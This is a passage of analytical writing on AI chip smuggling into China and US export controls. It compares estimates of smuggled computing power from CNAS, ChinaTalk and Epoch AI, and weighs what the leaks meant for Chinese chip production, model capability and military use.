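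Huang's admission that smuggling occurs carries more weight than his defence of Megaspeed, because the admission was against his company's interest. Nvidia's failure to find proof is weak evidence of Megaspeed's innocence, since Teter had put the company on the "no sell" list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. Huang did not estimate how many chips had been smuggled. He told senators that Nvidia was appointing a new chief compliance officer, creating a board committee on export controls and introducing software to track its chips.

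### Resources for enforcement

In 2024 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-east Asia and reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers, according to Grunewald and Fist. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit its investigations inside China. BIS's annual enforcement budget was about $55 million, while CNAS estimates that smugglers earned $140 million from three deals.

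American law gives sellers limited reason to help prevent smuggling. They face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties for other violations. Grunewald and Fist conclude that sellers have an incentive to check buyers only as much as they must to stay out of trouble, although they know more about those buyers than the government does.

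Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that Congress added $44 million for BIS and that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 budget year, a request that would double the bureau's workforce. BIS also announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor exports to China in the year to May 2026, but about $347 million of this came from Applied Materials and Cadence, over chipmaking equipment and chip design technology. The Justice and Commerce Departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

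Prosecutors allege that three people tried to order 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, using a false buyer in Thailand, and that a company's compliance checks stopped the deal before any chips left. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that 400 A100 chips reached China but investigators stopped two later shipments of newer chips.

Money may not be the only constraint on enforcement. The government blacklisted Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Secrecy during an investigation could account for some of the delay, but the department has not fully explained it.

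### The resale market in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them and talk to journalists. In the summer of 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

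Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and used them to estimate a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several brokers may advertise the same chips, and some may offer chips they have not yet obtained.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in roughly the three months of the H20 ban. One dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth. The B200 was the model most in demand, and it has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100. This fits the theory that a fixed smuggling cost per chip favours the best models, although buyers would also have wanted the B200 for its speed.

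Two deals in Epoch AI's records suggest how much buyers pay above the manufacturer's price. One dealer sold about 2,000 chips, worth around $50 million at the manufacturer's price, for $103 million, a premium of 106%. Another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, while Grunewald and Fist cite reports that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States.

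### The first estimates

In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. In June 2025 they estimated that about 140,000 chips had been smuggled in during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Much of this elevenfold increase reflects what journalists found between the two estimates, so it does not measure how fast smuggling grew.

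The two researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. They modelled two kinds of smuggler. Shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, while front companies that operate as real cloud providers buy large numbers from server makers and send some of the chips to China. If the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is correct, they made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024. Estimates of this share range from 1% to 40%.

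ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the method to 2025. Its simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents before the Super Micro case became public and 312,000 afterwards. The 30% increase came from a single indictment, which described smuggling that had already happened.

ChinaTalk then added the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but CNAS had assumed that about a third of them were weaker A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

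### Epoch AI's two routes

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two calculations. One counts chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other estimates resales inside China. Every successfully smuggled chip should appear in both, so the two should roughly agree.

For the diversion route, Epoch AI listed the publicly reported cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It made three adjustments:

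- Some chips may not have reached China. The simulation counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
- Some reports may be wrong or exaggerated, so it multiplies the total by a factor with a median of 80%.
- Most smuggling goes unnoticed, so it divides by a detection rate with a median of about 25%.

The result is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

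The resale route multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips per year, with a higher limit during the H20 ban. It then allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling by assuming that about 82% of chips pass through dealers. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of 146,000. The full simulation also allows for a few very large dealers, which raises the total. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

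Epoch AI combined the routes by averaging a random result from each, with more weight on diversion. It repeated this many times and reported the median, 660,000. That figure is closer to the resale result, despite the greater weight on diversion, because averaging raises the median when a few possible values are very high. For example, if each route were equally likely to give 400,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million, each would have a median of 600,000, but their unweighted averages would have a median of 800,000.

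Averaging also narrows the range, because two independent draws are seldom both extreme. The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, has a higher lower bound than either route's own range. This narrowing is reasonable if the routes' errors are independent, but if the same mistake affected both, the true uncertainty would be wider.

The table compares the estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
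|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

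### What the detection rate does to the total

Dividing the 282,000 known H100-equivalents by a detection rate of 25% gives 1.13 million, more than twice Epoch AI's diversion estimate. The other two adjustments account for most of the difference. The first counts only 75% of the Super Micro chips and half of Megaspeed's, the midpoints of the assumed ranges, which leaves 190,000. The second multiplies by 80% to allow for errors in the reports, which leaves 152,000. Dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000.

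This is still above the published 530,000. The remaining gap probably comes from the simulation, because the median of many random combinations differs from the result of using a single middle value for each input. Averaging with the resale route then raises the final figure to 660,000.

| Detection rate | Known cases without adjustment | After the other adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
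| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Raising the assumed detection rate from 10% to 80% cuts the estimated total to an eighth. Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the rate as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another, which changes the lower end of the diversion estimate by about a quarter. It acknowledges that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between 10% and 80%.

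### How far to trust the totals

The median detection rate comes from studies of other crimes, chiefly tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that fraud is a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a company can go back through its earlier sales. That seems right for the Super Micro case, but fraud investigators can usually demand records from everyone involved, whereas BIS can do little inside China.

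The share of smuggling cases that investigators detect can also differ from the share of smuggled chips they detect. Suppose smugglers moved 600,000 chips, half through a few large schemes and half through hundreds of small dealers. If investigators found 60% of the chips in the large schemes and 5% of the chips sold by small dealers, they would know about 195,000 chips, or about a third of the total, but would miss nearly all the dealers. Large schemes should be easier to notice, which would make 25% too low as a detection rate for chips and the estimate too high.

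Investigations take years, and lawyers expect many of the current ones to lead to charges only later, so the share of 2025 smuggling known by April 2026 was probably lower than it will eventually be. In the autumn of 2026 American prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of servers to China. At the Super Micro servers' price per unit of computing power, that is about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of Epoch AI's known total. More such cases involving shipments before 2026 would gradually show whether 25% was too high.

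Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for 252,000 of the 282,000 known H100-equivalents, or 89%. The result of the simplified calculation above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted nothing, and rise to about 780,000 if they found all 50,000 missing chips in China.

Overlap between sources is a smaller problem. Dealers told the Financial Times that Super Micro's servers were popular, so some of the chips they sold in China probably came from the Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI averages its two estimates instead of adding them, so a chip that appears in both does not inflate the total. Some chips may also appear twice within the diversion list, if a dealer's stock came from one of the large schemes, but dealers account for only 3% of that list.

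Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips were about a third of China's computing power excludes chips rented abroad. Chips bought legally or made at home come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so 660,000 smuggled ones are 35% of the total. The estimated range for smuggled chips gives shares from 19% to 57%. ChinaTalk puts the chips rented abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Including them would reduce the smuggled share to about 23%.

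The H100-equivalent also measures only peak performance, and nobody has published how much of the smuggled hardware is running. Nvidia says it does not support diverted systems. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether engineers outside Nvidia can keep large clusters of these systems working.

### A later estimate from trade data

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) offers a separate analysis that does not depend on a detection rate. It reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia. Because dealing in the chips is legal in China, an importer there has less reason to hide a shipment than the exporter in Malaysia.

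Part of the gap has other possible explanations. China may record a server assembled in Malaysia as an import from Malaysia even if it was sold through Hong Kong, in which case Malaysia would record the export under a different destination. The customs category also includes servers without restricted chips.

If the whole gap consisted of restricted servers at the Super Micro price, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the recorded values were resale prices, which are 1.5 to 2 times as high, it would represent 90,000 to 120,000. These figures are 14% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, and they cover shipments through only one country. The gap cannot be added to the April estimate, because that estimate may already include the same servers. The gap also excludes any shipment that the importer declared as something else.

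## Whether the leaks defeated the aims

By the spring of 2026 about two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies had come through leaks in the American chip controls, counting lawful routes as well as smuggling. Yet China had only about a seventh of the world's total. If the aim was to keep China from getting advanced chips, the controls failed. They may still have raised China's costs, kept American models ahead or limited what the Chinese military can do.

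### Computing power

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up every source of chips it could find and put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
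| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second analyst at ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI work requires. The two had not shared their numbers beforehand, but he warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Most of the legal imports were also leaks in a broad sense. About 400,000 of the 460,000 were chips such as the H800 and H20, which American companies designed to fit the thresholds. Together with smuggled and rented chips, they make up about 1.9 million of the 2.8 million. This is the most pessimistic way to count, because the thresholds did weaken some of these chips.

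China's share of the world's computing power depends on whether one counts ownership, location or use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That share was falling and excluded smuggled chips, which add about 3%, and rented chips, which add about 5%, for a total of roughly 13%. Epoch AI also estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

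ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November 2026 rental rule, estimates that rented chips now make up about a fifth of China's supply, or around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That implies a total near 6 million. This total comes from a different model than April's, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but some of the growth is real. Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that probably serve Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, and Huawei will make almost 900,000 in 2026. The world's stock was also growing quickly. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

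China is further behind in the large clusters that leading models need than in total computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. ChinaTalk calculates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters than domestic chips.

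### Chinese chip production

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers have produced. In ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head comes second with about 70,000 H100-equivalents, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship.

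High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. About a third of its 2026 chips use foreign memory. About 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 rule or memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use other smuggled memory. Half of the 2026 chips are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's best 2025 chip and probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory. The stockpile has lasted longer than Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish it this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

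Manufacturing is the second limit. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Huawei reduced the silicon in its newest design from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably to lose fewer chips to defects. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

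Within China, however, Huawei is winning customers. During 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new computing power there, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the H20 ban. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion.

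The controls probably did little to create China's ambition to build its own chip industry, which dates from long before 2022, but they did give Huawei customers. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030, and the state has since invested heavily in the effort, including through a venture fund of about $138 billion, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*. Subsidies would therefore have supported Huawei even without the controls. But the subsidies did not persuade Chinese companies to give up Nvidia's chips while they could still buy them, and the H20 ban removed that choice for a few months.

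American and allied rules on lithography machines and memory also limit how many chips Huawei can make, while the rules on Nvidia's chips raise demand for Huawei's. As long as factories and memory limit its production, the extra demand mostly raises its prices and profits. Huawei can spend those profits on research, so the effect on its output may come years later.

### Price, electricity and engineering time

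Chinese developers pay roughly the market price to rent chips, while smuggled chips have sold for as much as twice the manufacturer's price.

The extra cost of using domestic chips depends on the work. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 does 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic, so replacing 1,000 of them takes 6,750 Huawei chips and costs $135 million instead of $40 million. But the B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth, so for work that depends on memory speed alone, 2,000 Huawei chips could replace them for the same $40 million. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real difference larger in both cases.

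Electricity adds less to the cost. China generates about twice as much of it as the United States, and Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese developers lack chips and memory rather than electricity.

The lost engineering time is harder to measure. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. In November 2026 the developer Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

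In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and limited capital for the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. With so much less revenue, they would own fewer chips than their American rivals even if they could buy any they wanted.

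### The lead in models

Several groups have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. The table gives their results, in months where they used months.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Tests by CAISI, a US government agency | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Best open-weight Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
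| Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench test | October 2026 | 3% lower score |
| Artificial Analysis's index | November 2026 | Score of 47 against 65 |

The first result comes from Epoch AI. The second comes from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, and the third from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers the fourth, and Tom's Hardware covers the fifth.

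The measures in months agree fairly well, at roughly half a year, but the scores do not, since 47 is 28% below 65. When the best models score close to the maximum on a test, a gap of a few percent can represent months of progress. The same problem may affect Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concluded from benchmark scores that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely".

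The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how it compared with American models depended on the test. It beat the leading American models at designing web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as the end of the American lead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models at finding and exploiting security flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four and probably six months behind overall. He added that "the months are denser now". When models improve faster, a six-month lag is a larger difference in what they can do.

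A steady lag is not a measure of the controls' effect, because Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. CNAS (2026) lists distillation, chip smuggling and industrial espionage among the ways Chinese developers make up for a large and growing deficit in computing power. If distillation shortens the lag, the controls may have slowed independent Chinese research by more than seven months. But if American companies lead mainly because they have more money and staff, the controls may account for less of the lag.

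### Military use

The public evidence on military use is limited. The most concrete evidence is the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted to use AI for defence and attack, but this shows only their intention.

Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at the December 2026 hearing, saying that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, "including sales to Chinese military companies" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She offered no evidence in the statement. A sale to such a company also wouldn't prove military use, because many companies that the Pentagon labels this way mostly serve civilians. ChinaTalk notes that the phone maker Xiaomi was on one such list in 2021 and was removed after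 it sued.

None of this public evidence identifies a weapon or operation that restricted chips made possible, or one that the controls prevented, though intelligence agencies may know more. The controls probably do less to limit military uses than they do elsewhere, because many military tasks need far fewer chips than training a leading model, and the government can move chips from civilian work, as Olson's account of wartime shortages would predict. Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so any army with a few servers could run it. If the Chinese military gets its best models this way, the controls affect it mainly by weakening or delaying those models.

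### Studies with a comparison group

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, uses data on supply relationships to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar companies. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. Together they lost $130 billion in stock-market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. The researchers found no sign that the companies moved their supply chains home or to allied countries.

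That study measures the cost to the country imposing the controls but not China's losses. Share prices also reflect what investors expected at the time. Most of the controls in the sample applied to named companies rather than to chips above a threshold. Nvidia's later growth suggests that investors' fears poorly predicted how the chip rules would affect their main target.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, by Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence that restrictions stimulate competitors. After China's earlier restrictions on rare earths, patents and exports grew more in the industries abroad that depended most on these metals, which supports the idea that scarcity makes buyers innovate. But manufacturers found it much easier to reduce the dysprosium in magnets than SMIC is finding it to make advanced chips without advanced machines. Demand for electric cars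 and wind turbines was also growing at the time, which could account for part of the result.

The same method is hard to apply to Chinese AI developers. The chip rules reached all of them at once, so none can serve as the unaffected group. American developers are a poor substitute because every chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to them. Counting research papers wouldn't help, since companies have reasons to stop publishing and to hide which chips they used.

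### Three positions on the controls

Some analysts think leaky controls still buy time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls American enforcement "too little, too late", but argues that the controls have still substantially slowed China. It argues that they hold back the whole industry more than they stop any single training run, because the industry also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. This would explain how a Chinese company can release an excellent model while China has a tenth of the world's chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The best evidence for this view is Huawei's small output and China's small share of computing power.

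Others conclude from the same figures that the rules are too weak. The American AI developer Anthropic says that loopholes and distillation have kept Chinese companies close behind, and that stopping both could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would profit from stricter rules. CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, recommends several bills, including one to press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and one to tie chip exports to what China can make itself.

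The strongest evidence for this position is the size of the leaks that BIS could have stopped. ChinaTalk estimates that each 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power stopped by the new rental rule would delay the growth of China's most useful computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title would thus require stopping a bit more than half of the rented computing power. Some barriers have already held. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-east Asia, about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply, and BIS returned the applications without approving them.

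These two groups disagree less than they seem to, and can both be right, because they use different comparisons. The first compares China today with China under free trade, and the second with China under controls that work.

Nvidia's leadership disagrees with both. In December 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters that he supported export controls in principle, but that they had not slowed China (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He also warned that the controls were helping Nvidia's Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times. Evidence for this view includes Huawei's growing sales and the shrinking gap on some benchmarks. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes part of China's progress to researchers learning to get more out of domestic hardware, according to Mint.

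Huang has a large financial interest in the argument, and one of his supporting claims was wrong. He said in 2025 that Chinese buyers would not accept weakened chips, but they had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s at the start of that year. At the Senate hearing in December 2026 he conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS. This concession was about how China obtains restricted chips, so he could still believe that the restrictions help Huawei.

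The argument depends on what would happen if Nvidia could sell freely. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the demand, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Americans sell. Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s in 2026 fits that prediction, but Nvidia's defenders can answer that three years of controls had taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a country that had never faced the controls.

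### China without the smuggled chips

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The years before them are a poor guide because demand for AI chips grew enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first rule. ChinaTalk estimates that in the two years when China could buy A100s freely, it bought the equivalent of only about 62,000 H100s. Chinese companies would certainly have bought far more after 2022 without the rules, but how many more would have depended on their money and on Beijing's policy.

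It is easier to estimate how much computing power China would have had if the existing rules had stopped all smuggling. Epoch AI's count of legal and domestic chips and ChinaTalk's count of rented ones add up to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table adds Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of smuggled chips to this figure. The last column shows how long a delay the loss of the smuggled chips would have caused, assuming China's computing power doubles every year.

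| Estimate | Smuggled chips | China's total with smuggling | Share lost without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 2.5 million | 12% | 2 months |
| Median | 660,000 | 2.9 million | 23% | 4.5 months |
| High | 1.6 million | 3.8 million | 42% | 9.5 months |

If the total tripled every year instead, the median delay would be about three months. Stopping all smuggling would have cut China's share of a world total of 20 million from 14% to 11% at the median estimate, and from 19% to 11% at the high one. The delay in models would probably be shorter than the delay in computing power, because Chinese developers can distil American models.

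These figures are an upper limit on how far perfect enforcement against chip smuggling would have set China back, because they assume that buyers would not have replaced the smuggled chips. Many would have rented chips abroad, bought H20s while those were legal, or used domestic chips. Epoch AI found signs of this switching in 2025. Smuggling increased while the H20 was banned, and demand on the grey market seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the ban. If buyers had replaced half of the smuggled chips, the median loss would have been 12% and the delay about two months.

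The limit applies only to computing power counted in H100-equivalents. Smugglers favour the newest chips, which are easier to combine into large clusters than the substitutes, so the loss to the most demanding training runs could have been greater. The calculation also leaves out the smuggled memory inside Huawei's chips.

How close China would come to the limit depends on the substitutes still available. At the end of 2025 Huawei still had enough foreign memory for about 430,000 more chips, so it could have supplied some of the displaced buyers if its manufacturers had enough capacity. Other buyers could have rented chips abroad. Epoch AI expects that memory to run out during 2026, and the November 2026 rule restricts renting. If BIS enforces the rule, each smuggled chip that officials stop from now on should reduce China's computing power by more than it would have in 2025.
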